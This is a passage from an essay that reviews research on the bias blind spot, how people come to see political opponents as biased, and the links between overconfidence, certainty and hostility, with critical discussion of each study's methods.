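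All of the groups may be right about their own insight. Varsity athletes probably know more than others about how crowded their weight room is, and they also benefit from keeping others out. If they made a mistake, it was seeing mainly knowledge in their teammates and mainly self-interest in everyone else.

### One belief, several biases

Oeberst and Imhoff (2023), in *Toward Parsimony in Bias Research*, propose that 17 biases usually studied separately could come from six basic beliefs combined with confirmation bias, the tendency to process information in ways that fit what one already believes. For example, the belief "my group is good" would lead people to excuse their own group's bad behavior. The belief "I make correct assessments" would lead people to think they are less biased than others, which is called the bias blind spot. It would also lead to hostile media bias, in which both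 sides of a conflict think the same news report is slanted against them.

Oeberst and Imhoff argue that people come to trust their own judgment by generalizing from thousands of correct expectations, such as that night will follow day or that their keys will be where they left them. Many of their mistakes never come to light. Confirmation bias then makes their other beliefs seem correct as well, which strengthens this trust. People don't have the same access to others' experience, so they don't come to trust others' judgment in the same way. When someone disagrees with them, they therefore suspect that the other person is mistaken. Oeberst and Imhoff accept that a motive, such as a wish to feel superior, could strengthen any of these biases, but deny that one is necessary.

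They have not yet tested this proposal. If it is right, biases based on the same belief should correlate more strongly than biases based on different ones. Mandel and colleagues found that people with a large blind spot for one bias tended to have large blind spots for others. One underlying belief could explain this, but so could a general wish to look good.

If Oeberst and Imhoff are right, it is also harder to show that partisans have a motive. Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski randomly assigned people to Team Spain, and these people accepted flattering claims about Spain too easily, apparently out of loyalty. But they might have applied the belief "my group is good" to their new team without wanting anything to be true.

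### Does the question suggest the answer?

Mandel and colleagues suspect that the blind spot is largely a product of the surveys used to measure it. A typical question begins with a statement that psychologists have found some bias in people. Participants may repeat that statement when they answer about the average person, but they are freer to choose an answer about themselves because the statement isn't about them in particular.

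In two experiments with 1,057 people in total, 74% and 78% of participants rated other people's bias above the middle of the scale on average, while 50% and 62% did so for their own. Participants' ratings of themselves also varied more than their ratings of others. Both results fit the explanation, but they would also fit most other explanations. Participants differ from one another but were all rating the same average person, so their ratings of themselves should vary more in any case.

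Mandel and colleagues did not vary the wording, which would have been a more direct test. The explanation also doesn't work for the weight-room experiment, in which nobody told the athletes that either group was biased. It may still account for some of the gap in the standard surveys. Students in Pronin and colleagues' first survey rated a parent as about as unbiased as themselves, and Mandel and colleagues point out that a general statement about people is less of a guide to someone you know well.

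### Does intelligence help?

Mandel and colleagues report that West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012) found larger blind spots in people who scored higher on several measures of thinking ability and open-mindedness. Intelligent people might instead have had smaller blind spots if they understood their own minds better. Their larger blind spots might have been justified if they really were less biased than others, but people with larger blind spots were generally no less biased when the researchers tested them for the biases in question.

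West and colleagues used participants' self-reported scores on a college entrance exam. Mandel and colleagues instead gave people a short ability test, and in both of their experiments, people with higher scores tended to have a slightly larger blind spot (a correlation of 0.20). This was because they rated themselves as less biased in the first experiment and others as more biased in the second.

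The second experiment also tested people for six biases. Those with higher ability were less prone to three of them, including judging a decision by how it turned out and accepting a bad argument because its conclusion is believable. But this did not explain their larger blind spots. People with larger blind spots were less biased only on the halo effect, in which attractive people seem better in other ways too.

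The experiment could have missed some accurate self-knowledge, because it measured each bias crudely, with one short task. Scopelliti and colleagues (2015) found no link between the blind spot and verbal exam scores, but a slightly smaller blind spot among people with higher math scores. Overall, ability doesn't reliably shrink the blind spot, and there is little evidence that more able people are right to think they are so much less biased than others.

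### Biases that people accept in themselves

Some people know what is influencing them and approve of it. In *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning*, Cusimano and Lombrozo (2023) asked Americans about beliefs such as that God exists, that people have free will or that police are biased against minorities. Participants rated their evidence for each belief and whether holding it would make them a better or more helpful person. Among the fifth of beliefs with the highest moral value, participants held the belief in 43% of cases where they said their evidence did not favor it. Kunda's theory that people accept a conclusion only if they can defend it to a neutral observer doesn't seem to cover these cases.

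In a second study, 1,070 people read about one of two real studies of tipping in Houston restaurants. The two tipping studies used similar methods, but one found that white customers tipped more than others and the other found no difference. Some participants learned only the methods and aims, while others also learned the results. Those who learned that tipping differed by race rated that study's quality lower (3.49 on a seven-point scale) than those who knew only its methods and aims (3.84). Learning the other study's result did not affect how people rated its quality.

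Prior beliefs are an unlikely explanation, because people in a pilot survey had guessed, on average, that Black customers tipped less. Participants who read the unwelcome result were also more likely to say their judgment had been influenced by the idea that it is disrespectful to form beliefs about people based on their race. Across all groups, 74% said this idea had influenced them by the right amount.

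A third study compared how 700 people rated themselves with how they rated others. The blind spot disappeared among those who read that tipping differed by race and didn't accept the finding. They thought concern about respect had affected them about as much as it affected others. Those who accepted the finding thought this concern had affected others more. For ordinary wishful thinking, participants as a whole still saw less bias in themselves.

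The questions may have encouraged these admissions. In the second study, participants had just said how disrespectful they thought it was to use race in this way, and the survey reminded them of their answer before asking whether it had influenced them. The survey also asked about influence, not bias, and people who think it right to demand strong evidence for a harmful claim may not consider doing so a bias. Similarly, Ehrlinger and colleagues' students thought that their own group's background helped its members see clearly.

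## Why do disliked groups seem more biased?

Pronin and colleagues' students compared themselves with the average American or the average classmate, about whom few people have strong feelings. In *Everyone I Don't Like Is Biased* (2026), Walker and colleagues had people compare themselves with someone they liked or disliked. In their first experiment, participants thought they were considerably less biased than the average survey respondent and less biased than an acquaintance they disliked, but they did not think they were less biased than someone they knew and liked.

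In two further experiments, Democrats and Republicans judged themselves somewhat less biased than members of their own party and much less biased than members of the other party.

The usual explanations of the bias blind spot don't fully account for why disliked people seem more biased than friends. The introspection illusion alone should make both seem more biased than oneself, because people can't search a friend's thoughts any more than an enemy's. Mandel and colleagues' criticism of the survey questions applies mainly to ratings of the average person, not of an acquaintance. Familiarity can't be the whole explanation either, because participants knew the disliked person too, though perhaps less well.

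In all three experiments, participants' feelings about the other person statistically mediated the effect. Their feelings depended on whom they were judging, and were correlated with how much less biased than that person they thought they were. Walker and colleagues take this to mean that feelings guide judgments of bias, but the results could be the same if the judgments guided the feelings.

Suppose someone has 100 acquaintances and 20 of them seem biased. This person dislikes 10 of those 20 because they seem biased, and 8 of the other 80 for unrelated reasons. Of the 18 disliked acquaintances, 10 (56%) seem biased, compared with 10 (12%) of the other 82. If a researcher asks this person to think of someone they dislike, they will probably pick someone who seems biased. In a mediation analysis, dislike could then appear to explain the judgment of bias, although it has no effect on that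 judgment in this example.

Comparing the two parties raises a similar problem. Participants probably like members of the other party less, but they probably also disagree with them and get their news from different sources. Any of these could make participants see them as biased.

### Expecting everyone else to be a partisan

Naive realism could explain why people suspect their opponents even without disliking them. Robinson, Keltner and colleagues (1995) tested this with Stanford students in *Actual Versus Assumed Differences in Construal*. In the summer of 1989, they questioned 27 pro-choice and 25 pro-life students from campus groups about abortion. In a second study, 23 liberals and 20 conservatives read about the death of Michael Griffith, a young Black man who was hit by a car in 1986 as he fled white pursuers in Howard Beach, New York City.

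Students in both studies used a seven-point scale to rate how much politics had influenced their own views, their side's views and the other side's views.

| Who judged | Themselves | Own side | Other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-choice students | 3.8 | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| Pro-life students | 2.2 | 4.4 | 5.1 |
| Liberals (Howard Beach) | 4.2 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Conservatives (Howard Beach) | 3.7 | 5.4 | 5.7 |

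All four groups thought politics had influenced their opponents most. But students saw a bigger difference between themselves and their own side than between their own side and the other side. They seem to have thought of themselves as unusually fair-minded members of a rather partisan group.

They also overestimated how far apart the two sides were. In the Howard Beach study, students judged whether, for example, the pursuers had deliberately chased Griffith into traffic and whether he had taken cocaine that night. On a scale from 0 to 100, where higher scores were harsher on the pursuers, liberals averaged 63 and conservatives 54. The gap was 9 points, but both groups expected about 36. Both also expected the average conservative to be more lenient toward the pursuers than any conservative in the study actually was.

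Students in a psychology class made a similar error on another questionnaire on abortion. Of the strongly pro-life students, 82% agreed that more women would die from illegal abortions if the courts restricted legal ones. Pro-choice students guessed that 25% of this group would agree, and pro-life students guessed 41%. But neither side overestimated the gap between their views on whether restrictions would lead to more birth control or whether most unwanted babies would find adoptive parents.

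Sixteen politically neutral students in the Howard Beach study expected an even larger gap, of 41 points. Since these students belonged to neither side, and partisans misjudged their own side as well, hostility toward opponents can't be the main cause of the error. Robinson and colleagues attribute the error to a shared, exaggerated idea of how much partisanship affects what people believe. *Misperceptions in Intergroup Conflict* also reports that partisans exaggerated their disagreements over abortion and politics, especially about values central to their own ideology.

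This kind of error could still produce hostility. A liberal who thinks conservatives would excuse Griffith's pursuers regardless of the evidence has a reason to consider conservatives biased, and perhaps to dislike them. But the samples were small and came from one university, and some students may have pictured an extreme partisan even though the researchers asked about an average one.

The partisans in Walker and colleagues' study distinguished more sharply between the parties than these students did. That would fit the idea that dislike makes opponents seem biased, since Americans now rate the other party more coldly than they did in 1989. But the questions were also different. Members of a campus abortion group may readily admit that politics influences their friends without thinking that it makes their friends biased.

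### Two sides in 2016

The two sides were sharply divided during the 2016 presidential campaign. In *The objectivity illusion and voter polarization in the 2016 presidential election*, Schwalbe, Cohen and Ross (2020) surveyed 870 Mechanical Turk workers on the day of the first debate between Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton. Participants rated how much three good influences, such as knowledge of facts and history, and four bad ones, such as misinformation and self-interest, had shaped the views of each candidate's average supporter. The table shows the average rating for good influences minus the average for bad ones, so a negative score means that participants thought bias mattered more.

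| Who judged | Trump's supporters | Clinton's supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's supporters | 1.31 | −2.85 |
| Clinton's supporters | −3.09 | 1.20 |
| Undecided voters | −1.93 | −1.52 |

Schwalbe and colleagues call the difference between a person's scores for the two sides the objectivity illusion. They describe the illusion as the belief that one's own views, unlike the other side's, are free of bias and preconception. They don't assume that either side's ratings are wrong.

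Partisans rated their own side about 3 points higher than the undecided voters did, but rated the other side only about 1.3 points lower. If the undecided voters are the standard, most of the gap comes from partisans being generous to their own side rather than harsh to the other. This standard is imperfect, because undecided voters may distrust anyone with a firm political view, and the neutral students in Robinson and colleagues' study misjudged both sides.

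Two days before the election, the researchers ran a second study, about one person instead of a whole group. They randomly assigned 1,715 people to read an invented blog post supporting either Clinton or Trump. The posts had the same supposed author and were meant to be equally good. Undecided voters rated the author close to zero whichever candidate he supported. Partisans gave him 2.66 if he supported their candidate and −1.57 if he supported the other one. This gap is as large as the one in the first study, although participants had just read the author's arguments and had no personal history with him. Again, partisans' ratings were further from the undecided voters' when they agreed with him.

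### What the objectivity illusion predicted

Schwalbe and colleagues questioned 509 people from their first study again after the last debate, more than three weeks later. They used the first day's answers to compare people one standard deviation above average on the objectivity illusion with people one standard deviation below.

| Later response | Low illusion | High illusion |
|---|---|---|
| Said their candidate had won the debates | 64% | 91% |
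| Chose a book favoring the other candidate as a possible prize | 40.2% | 15.9% |
| Switched sides or became undecided | 15.4% | 1.1% |

People high in the illusion also tended to support their candidate more strongly by the end, though the correlation was small (0.15). The link remained after the researchers adjusted for how strongly people supported their candidate at the start and how they rated each side on traits such as honesty and warmth. These ratings are a rough measure of hostility, so the result is some evidence that seeing the other side as biased matters apart from disliking it.

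The evidence on antipathy is weaker. The stronger people's illusion, the more upset they said they would be if their child married a strong supporter of the other candidate's party (a correlation of 0.33). Adjusting for the strength of their support barely changed the estimated effect. Adjusting for the trait ratings as well cut it by nearly half, though it remained statistically significant. The researchers asked about marriage only at the end, so people might have felt the same way before the study began.

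Adjusting for trait ratings doesn't fully remove hostility either. These ratings correlated above 0.75 with ratings of what had influenced each side, and Schwalbe and colleagues acknowledge that both may partly reflect a general tendency to praise one side and criticize the other. In the second study, people high in the illusion were more likely to call their opponents evil, but adjusting for the author's traits removed this link. Schwalbe and colleagues don't claim to have shown cause and effect.

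They do suggest how the illusion could sustain itself. People who scored high on it were more likely to think their candidate had won the first debate, and those who thought so became more committed to the candidate and more convinced of their own side's objectivity over time. *When politics trumps truth* (Schwalbe, Joseff and colleagues, 2024) reports a later study of news headlines, with census-matched samples of 630 and 1,100 American adults. According to Stanford University's *New study shows that partisanship trumps truth*, believing one's own side to be more objective than the other was among the strongest predictors of bias, along with extreme views of Trump and one-sided news habits.

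### How a disagreement becomes a fight

Kennedy and Pronin (2008), in *When disagreement gets ugly*, describe a bias-perception conflict spiral. People see someone who disagrees with them as biased, so they treat that person as an adversary to defeat. The other person takes this aggression as a sign of bias and responds in kind, which seems to confirm the original judgment.

Psychology in Action's *Biased About Biases* describes a study in which participants read a university president's explanation of her position on affirmative action. The more they disagreed with her, the more biased they thought she was. The researchers varied how extreme her position was, but this had no significant effect. They could not assign participants' opinions, so the link between disagreement and perceived bias is correlational.

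Next, participants considered how to deal with a US senator who opposed them on an issue they cared about. A psychological profile described the senator as either prone to bias or relatively objective. Participants who read that the senator was prone to bias were more inclined to attack the senator's credibility and less inclined to listen carefully. Nearly everyone still preferred cooperation, but by a smaller margin if the senator was described as biased.

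The last part varied whether an opponent behaved competitively or cooperatively. When the opponent was competitive, participants saw more bias in the opponent, had less hope of settling the disagreement peacefully, and were more inclined to respond aggressively.

Experiments therefore support two of the links, from seeing bias to acting competitively and from facing a competitive opponent to seeing bias. But a quarrel can fade even if every link is real. If each reply is 80% as harsh as the remark before it, the fifth reply is about a third as harsh as the first remark. If each reply is 20% harsher instead, the fifth is about two and a half times as harsh. To show that the spiral escalates, researchers would have to follow real opponents through several rounds.

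Judgments of bias may lead to aggression without increasing dislike. In two experiments in *Bombing versus negotiating* (Pronin, Kennedy and Butsch, 2006), participants read descriptions of terrorists as either rational and objective or irrational and biased. Those who read that terrorists were biased favored military action more and diplomacy less. Participants' beliefs about whether terrorists could reason mediated this effect, but their feelings about terrorists did not. This makes sense because negotiating with someone who can't follow an argument seems pointless whether or not you hate them.

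Confidence in their own view can also make people more combative. Rios, DeMarree and Statzer found that people became more competitive in a conflict after being made to feel that their attitude was the correct one, but not after being made to feel clearer about what their attitude was.

### Does the dislike come first?

Walker and colleagues' results suggest that dislike distorts judgments of bias, and research on moral character makes this more plausible. People judge those they like as having better characters than those they dislike or feel neutral about. *Moderators of the Liking Bias in Judgments of Moral Character* (Bocian, Baryla and Wojciszke, 2021) reports a study of 792 people in which this effect became much weaker when participants learned that attitudes bias moral judgments. They would have had little reason to correct for their liking if they had considered it good evidence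 of someone's character. But the study measured judgments of character, not of bias, and the effect may come more from favoring people one likes than from being unfair to people one dislikes. The comparison with undecided voters in 2016 also suggests this.

There is also evidence that beliefs about a group can cause dislike. *Asymmetric polarization* (2026) reports that Democrats dislike Republicans partly because they think Republicans harm disadvantaged groups. It supports this with experiments on that belief as well as ordinary mediation analysis. Believing that opponents are biased might cause dislike in the same way. In another set of experiments, described in Nautilus' *Are You a Naive Realist?*, Europeans who read about naive realism became more accepting of Moroccan immigrants. Reading about it might have made them doubt their own objectivity or reminded them to be tolerant.

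Disagreement could lead people both to dislike a group and to see it as biased. In *Beyond Observational Relationships*, Gidron, Adams and colleagues (2025) gave people in ten countries either a prompt about economic or cultural issues or a nonpolitical one. Those given the political prompts trusted their opponents less. If the same disagreements also make opponents seem biased, as they did in the study of the university president, dislike and perceived bias would occur together even if neither caused the other. Competition might have a similar effect. *The Adversarial Mindset* (2020) proposes that rivals judge themselves too favorably and expect their counterparts to be biased in the opposite direction.

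Dislike and perceived bias probably increase each other, but the evidence is uneven. In experiments, making an opponent seem more biased has made people more combative. The evidence that dislike makes someone seem biased comes mainly from mediation analysis and research on other judgments. A direct test could have a stranger be friendly or rude about something irrelevant, then give participants an argument from that stranger. If the rude stranger seemed more biased even to participants who agreed with the argument, dislike would be distorting their judgment. To test whether perceived bias causes dislike, researchers could describe an opponent as biased or objective, as Kennedy and Pronin did with the senator, and ask participants how much they like that person.

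Such a test should measure contempt separately from anger. Thinking that an opponent is too biased ever to listen to reason is close to contempt. But although nearly all of Kennedy and Pronin's participants preferred to cooperate, they were more inclined to attack a biased senator than an objective one. Attacking is more typical of anger, while contemptuous people often ignore those they despise. If contempt replaced anger, a quarrel might die down even though each side still thought the other hopelessly biased.

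## Does hostility go with unjustified certainty?

Hostility might make people surer than they should be, because someone who thinks their opponents are too biased to be worth hearing has little reason to doubt their own view. Certainty might also lead to hostility, since a person who feels sure of the truth may lose patience with anyone who denies it. Studies of this question measure three different things that are easy to confuse.

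Certainty is how sure a person is that a belief is true. Overconfidence is confidence that exceeds measured accuracy or knowledge. Someone who is 99% sure that the Earth orbits the Sun is certain but not overconfident. Someone who expects to get six out of ten quiz questions right, and gets three, is overconfident without being certain of much. Belief superiority is the conviction that one's own view is more correct than the alternatives. An economist may be only 55% sure that a tax will work and still think this view is better supported than any other. Only overconfidence is unjustified by definition, and researchers have to check people's answers to detect it.

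### How bad luck can look like overconfidence

The simplest way to measure overconfidence is to subtract a person's actual score from the score they thought they would get. This can mislead researchers when they compare people who did well with people who did badly.

Suppose everyone in a large group takes a quiz of ten true-or-false questions. Each person knows four of the answers and guesses the other six, so they should expect about three correct guesses and a score of 7. They all understand this and estimate their score at 7.

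| Actual score | Share of people | Estimated score | Apparent overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or 5 | 11% | 7 | about +2 |
| 6 to 8 | 78% | 7 | 0 on average |
| 9 or 10 | 11% | 7 | about −2 |

The lowest scorers seem to overestimate themselves and the highest scorers seem too modest, although everyone knows the same amount and judges it correctly. The low scorers were unlucky. On a second quiz of the same kind, they would average 7 and no longer seem overconfident. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Researchers can avoid the problem by using one quiz to sort people and another to measure their overconfidence. Luck can't make a large group seem overconfident overall, because good and bad guesses cancel out.

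### Do people know how little they know about politics?

The Dunning-Kruger effect is the tendency of people with little ability in an area to overestimate their competence in it. Ian Anson of the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, looked for it among 2,606 American adults, as Dolan (2018) reports in the PsyPost news article *People with less political knowledge think they know a lot about politics*. Participants answered five questions, such as who the energy secretary was and which party controlled the House of Representatives. Most did badly, and those who did worse were more likely to overestimate how well they had done. With only five questions, luck could explain much of this pattern.

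Luck does not explain Anson's other results well. Partisans with modest political knowledge became even more convinced that they were savvier than average after they were led to think about the opposing party. Anson also asked partisans to grade quizzes filled in by fictional members of the other party. Graders who knew little about politics based their marks much more on party than on the answers.

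This is close to contempt, because the graders were judging an opponent's competence with the evidence in front of them. But a grader who doesn't know who the energy secretary is can't tell whether the answer is right, and has to rely on what they already think of the other party. They might do that even if they felt no ill will toward it.

*People with the least political knowledge tend to be the most overconfident* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study by Erika Fulton and colleagues that used a much longer test. They gave 216 Americans 60 questions about politics and 20 on general knowledge. Luck moves a percentage score about three and a half times less with 60 questions than with five. Participants predicted their scores beforehand and then rated their confidence in each answer. On average they were slightly to moderately overconfident, and those who knew least were the most overconfident,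 but the largest group of participants was either well calibrated, meaning that their confidence matched their accuracy, or underconfident.

More conservative participants and those who liked quick, definite answers tended to be more overconfident. But political knowledge predicted the accuracy of people's confidence better than political orientation did, and well-informed liberals and conservatives were about equally good at judging what they knew.

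Hall and Smith (2025), in *They Know What They Know and It Ain’t Much*, found little sign of the Dunning-Kruger effect. They used data from 1,985 students in an introductory politics course over eleven semesters. The students averaged about 60% on a 42-question test and rated their knowledge of American politics modestly on a scale from 0 to 10. Hall told PsyPost that people will usually admit to knowing little about politics if asked (Dolan, 2025, *Study finds little evidence of the Dunning-Kruger effect in political knowledge*).

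Hall and Smith scored overconfidence by sorting students into fifths by self-rating and into fifths by test result, then subtracting one position from the other. The average difference was close to zero in every semester. But the method compares students only with one another, so the overall average has to be near zero however overconfident they are. If every student raised their self-rating by two points, nobody's position would change. The method can show whether one semester's students were more overconfident than another's, but not whether students were overconfident overall. A second method, based on how far each student was from the average, has the same weakness.

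The modest self-ratings are hard to check against a test. A 10 on the scale meant feeling able to run a presidential campaign, and a score of 60% on a civics test doesn't correspond to any particular rating. *Calibrating confidence* reports that the average gap between students' confidence and their knowledge shrank during an introductory course on American government, so at least some of those students had misjudged themselves at the start.

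Hall and Smith suggest that people seem overconfident when researchers ask how they did on a particular test, because they assume they did better than average. People are humbler when asked what they know about politics in general. This may well explain part of the disagreement, though it fits Fulton's study less well, because participants there rated their answers one by one. The two findings are also compatible, since someone who expects to score 50% and scores 30% admits to knowing little but is still overconfident.

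Both studies tested neutral facts about government, on which people have little reason to take sides. Participants in Stein and colleagues' study judged much more partisan material, and they kept endorsing false claims that suited their politics even when mistakes cost them money.

### Thinking one's own view is the best

Hall and Raimi (2018), in *Is belief superiority justified by superior knowledge?*, tested whether people who think their political views are superior to others' also know more. (This is Michael Hall, not the Hall of Hall and Smith.) On four political issues, people with strong belief superiority thought they knew more than others did, but they had the largest gaps between perceived and actual knowledge. Bad luck on the quiz can't easily explain this, because Hall and Raimi grouped people by belief superiority, not by quiz score. A general habit of rating oneself highly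 could explain it, since it would raise both belief superiority and perceived knowledge.

Hall and Raimi also gave people a choice of news articles. Those who felt superior were more likely to choose articles that supported their own view, and they readily admitted it when asked, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School. This makes it harder to argue that they reached their views by weighing both sides. Raimi attributes the choice to the discomfort of having one's beliefs challenged. Kiil's Danish surveys are a reason for caution about that explanation, because people who were good at accepting discomfort were no more willing to believe unwelcome facts.

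Belief superiority is an attitude to views rather than people, so a person can think their opinion is the best available without despising those who disagree. *Intellectualism, Anti-Intellectualism, and Epistemic Hubris in Red and Blue America* (Barker, DeTamble and Marietta, 2021) reports two nationally representative studies in which people who disliked intellectuals were more likely to express unwarranted certainty about facts, as were people who saw themselves as intellectuals and enjoyed learning for its own sake. Unjustified certainty may therefore go with hostility to a group, but it also goes with pride in being thoughtful.

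Mettler and Mondak (2024), in *Fact-opinion differentiation*, tested how well Americans could tell statements of fact from statements of opinion. The more affectively polarized people were, the more they treated their own side's statements as facts and the other side's as opinions. Someone who mistakes an opinion for a fact will feel entitled to certainty about something no evidence could settle. The result is a correlation, though, and people might also dislike opponents who seem to dispute plain facts.

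### Certain and outnumbered

In *Discordant Knowing*, Gollwitzer, Olcaysoy Okten and colleagues studied people who feel certain of something that they think most others reject or consider unknowable. They call this state discordant knowing. For example, a person might be sure that God exists while believing that most people think nobody can know. The researchers suspected that discordant knowing leads to fanaticism, which they measured as willingness to be aggressive, to ignore other people and to join extreme groups in support of the belief.

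In the first of nine studies, some participants wrote down something important that they were certain of, and others wrote down something they believed but had doubts about. Some of the certain participants then imagined a world in which most people called it knowable, and everyone else imagined one in which most people called it unknowable. They rated from 1 to 7 how threatened they would feel and how they would behave. The second study added a group that tried to see the situation in a more positive light before answering.

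| Situation | Threat (study 1) | Fanaticism (study 1) | Threat (study 2) | Fanaticism (study 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain, and most people call it unknowable | 3.63 | 3.43 | 3.52 | 3.54 |
| Doubtful, and most people call it unknowable | 2.98 | 2.85 | 2.89 | 2.55 |
| Certain, and most people call it knowable | 1.71 | 2.13 | 1.60 | 1.93 |
| Certain, opposed, and trying to see it positively | – | – | 2.51 | 2.89 |

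Certainty and opposition both mattered, and opposition mattered more. But all the averages were below the middle of the scale, so even people in the first row mostly rejected fanatical behavior. They were also predicting how they would act in an imaginary world.

The evidence about opposition is stronger than the evidence about certainty. People in the first and third rows had all written down something they were certain of, and were then randomly assigned what to imagine next. People in the second row had picked a different kind of belief. The effect remained after Gollwitzer and colleagues adjusted for topic and for whether the belief was positive or negative, but people may simply care more about the things they are certain of. To isolate certainty, researchers would have to raise or lower it for the same belief.

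The researchers argue that people become fanatical because they feel threatened. The last row supports this, since people who reinterpreted the situation felt less threatened and gave less fanatical answers. But asking people to look on the bright side might also have made their answers milder in general.

Later studies in the series used real disputes. Inducing discordant knowing about the 2020 presidential election or the morality of abortion made people's answers more fanatical. Fanatical opponents of vaccines and followers of a fanatical religious group also showed more discordant knowing than other people, though in those two studies the researchers only measured it and did not induce it.

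Someone with discordant knowledge may be right, as when they are sure that smoking causes cancer but live in a country where most people deny it. *Updating false beliefs* (Olcaysoy Okten, 2023) uses a different term, misplaced certainty, for unwarranted certainty that people keep despite evidence against it, and proposes that this certainty helps false beliefs survive.

The measure of fanaticism also combines aggression, which is typical of anger, with ignoring people, which is typical of contempt. Both increased in the first study, so certainty under opposition doesn't seem to produce aggression rather than ignoring, or the reverse.

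### Does certainty make people hostile?

*Political overconfidence worsens polarization in online debates* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study by Han Lin and Yonghwan Kim of overconfidence and hostility in real arguments. They surveyed 1,175 South Koreans in early 2022 and 948 of them again a month later. Talking politics online with people who disagreed was not by itself associated with affective polarization. But people who did this more also clicked "dislike" or posted hostile comments more often, and those who reacted in these ways were more polarized. The link between such conversations and hostile reactions was stronger among people who overestimated their political knowledge.

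Lin and Kim measured hostile reactions and polarization in the same second interview, so people may have posted hostile comments because they already disliked the other side. Some of the people they counted as overconfident may just have been unlucky on the quiz.

An experiment gives better evidence on the direction of causation. *Partisan, Humble Thyself* (2024) reports a test of messages designed to reduce overconfidence, with 1,049 American participants. Partisans encouraged to be humble judged the other party less negatively and were more willing to talk to its members. But a call for humility may also sound like a call for politeness, which could improve ratings without changing anyone's confidence.

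What people are certain about may matter as well. In *The misery of misbelief* (2026), Andras Molnar and George Loewenstein draw on four studies with 2,027 American adults to argue that people mind others being wrong much more than they mind disagreement. In one study, participants recalled a disagreement they had had. One had disagreed with someone over whether couples should live together before marriage, and saw this as a difference in priorities. Another had a friend who thought soda and fast food were harmless, and considered the friend mistaken, according to the University of Michigan's *The false and the furious*. People who thought the other person was wrong had felt more disturbed, frustrated and upset. But participants were recalling different disagreements, and a friend's diet may be more worrying than a friend's opinion of marriage.

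Another experiment described the same disagreement in two ways. *FALSE and FURIOUS* (Molnar and Loewenstein, 2020), a poster on an earlier version of the work, gives the text. Participants read that their neighbor Jill had taken down her banners for the mayor after reading that he was corrupt, but that they knew from a very reliable source that the story was made up. Some then read that they and Jill had "different beliefs" about the mayor, and others that Jill had "incorrect beliefs". Both groups had the same information, but Fortune (2026) reports that the second group was substantially more disturbed.

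Readers of the Jill story are supposed to be virtually certain that the mayor is innocent, so the wording changed how much they thought about Jill's error, not how sure they were of it. In a further study, participants read an invented tweet that contradicted their view on a divisive issue such as climate change. Those who were more confident that its author was wrong were more disturbed and more inclined to avoid or block the author. Confidence that the author merely had a different belief was not associated with these reactions. The study did not manipulate participants' confidence, and someone who already disliked such people might be quicker to call them wrong.

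Avoiding people is typical of contempt, but being upset by them is less typical. Molnar and Loewenstein suggest several reasons for the distress. False beliefs can lead to harmful decisions, and they threaten the feeling of sharing a reality with other people. They may also make the person who holds them seem biased or irrational, as naive realism predicts. None of these reasons requires the certainty to be unjustified, and the participants who thought Jill was wrong were right.

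### Does contempt make people certain?

In *Intellectual Humility and Perceptions of Political Opponents*, Stanley, Sinclair and Seli suggest that people may look down on their opponents so that they can dismiss opposing arguments and stay confident. They measured intellectual humility, the recognition that one's own beliefs might be wrong, with statements such as "I accept that my beliefs and attitudes may be wrong".

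In two surveys, 886 Americans took a position on one of six issues. They then rated how unintelligent, irrational and ignorant people on the other side were, and how unethical, immoral and bad in character. They also rated their overall impression of those people, from very negative to very positive. The table shows how each rating correlated with humility. If less humble people think worse of their opponents, the correlations should be negative in the first two columns and positive in the last.

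| Issue | Opponents unintelligent | Opponents immoral | Overall impression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | −0.25 | −0.30 | 0.18 |
| Carrying concealed guns | −0.37 | −0.49 | 0.05 |
| Immigration | −0.31 | −0.24 | 0.04 |
| Drone strikes | −0.25 | −0.19 | 0.22 |
| Fracking | −0.10 | 0.04 | −0.08 |
| Standardized testing | −0.34 | −0.34 | 0.13 |

Less humble people thought their opponents less intelligent and less moral on every issue except fracking. Their overall impression of their opponents was significantly worse only on abortion and drone strikes. The overall rating came from a single question, so it was probably less reliable than the others. Still, a survey that measured only how positively people felt about their opponents, as a feeling thermometer does, would have missed most of the connection between low humility and contemptuous judgments.

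In two more surveys, less humble people were less willing to be friends with someone on the other side, for all six issues. But these are correlations with self-reported humility, and people who want to appear reasonable may both claim to be humble and avoid calling opponents stupid. Low humility also isn't the same as overconfidence, since the researchers did not check whether people's beliefs were correct.

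Stanley and colleagues then ran two experiments. They told some participants, truthfully, that people on both sides of an issue were equally humble about their views. On a five-point scale of how unintelligent opponents seemed, this lowered ratings from 2.69 to 2.29 for concealed guns and from 2.16 to 1.82 for standardized testing. Ratings of immorality fell less, and the change was significant only for guns. Hartman and colleagues recommended a similar correction, about how reasonable opponents are.

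The comparison has a flaw. The researchers excluded 35 people from one experiment and 34 from the other for failing questions about what they had read, apparently all from the groups that received the information. If careless readers also tend to judge more harshly, removing them only from those groups would make the information look more effective than it was.

These experiments changed a judgment that is part of contempt, but they did not measure whether participants became less sure of their own position. Anson measured how much people thought they knew after thinking about the other party, but doing so could have stirred loyalty or rivalry as easily as contempt. None of these studies manipulated contempt and then measured certainty. Stanley and colleagues could have come close by asking participants at the end how likely it was that their own side was wrong.

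## When is it reasonable to dismiss another group as biased?

Stanley, Sinclair and Seli suspected that people look down on opponents so that they can ignore opposing arguments. But ignoring a source is sometimes sensible, as it was for smokers who discounted the tobacco industry's research in the 1950s. Some groups are less reliable than others, and a person who trusted them all equally would pick up more false beliefs. Philosophers have tried to work out when this kind of distrust is justified.

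### Why people who disagree seem biased

In *Bias* (2022), the Princeton philosopher Thomas Kelly argues that rationality often requires us to believe that people who disagree with us are biased, even if we know nothing about their psychology. His argument depends on his definition of bias, which, according to a critical review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, is a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness. For example, a biased coin is more likely to land on one side than the other, and a biased referee favors one team instead of being impartial.

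Suppose Ann and Ben, the two readers of the gun-law report, each estimate how far crime fell after each of ten laws, and Ann's estimate is higher every time. If hers are about right, Ben's are always too low, which is a systematic departure from accuracy. So if Ann stands by her estimates, she has to accept that his are biased in Kelly's sense. Ben can reason the same way about her. In a related paper, Kelly uses his account to explain why people who share our views seem less biased to us, and why accusations of bias so often provoke the same accusation in return.

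Ann and Ben can each reach this conclusion without disliking the other, and one of them may be right. But Ann's conclusion depends on her estimates, and if those are wrong, she will see bias in people who are accurate.

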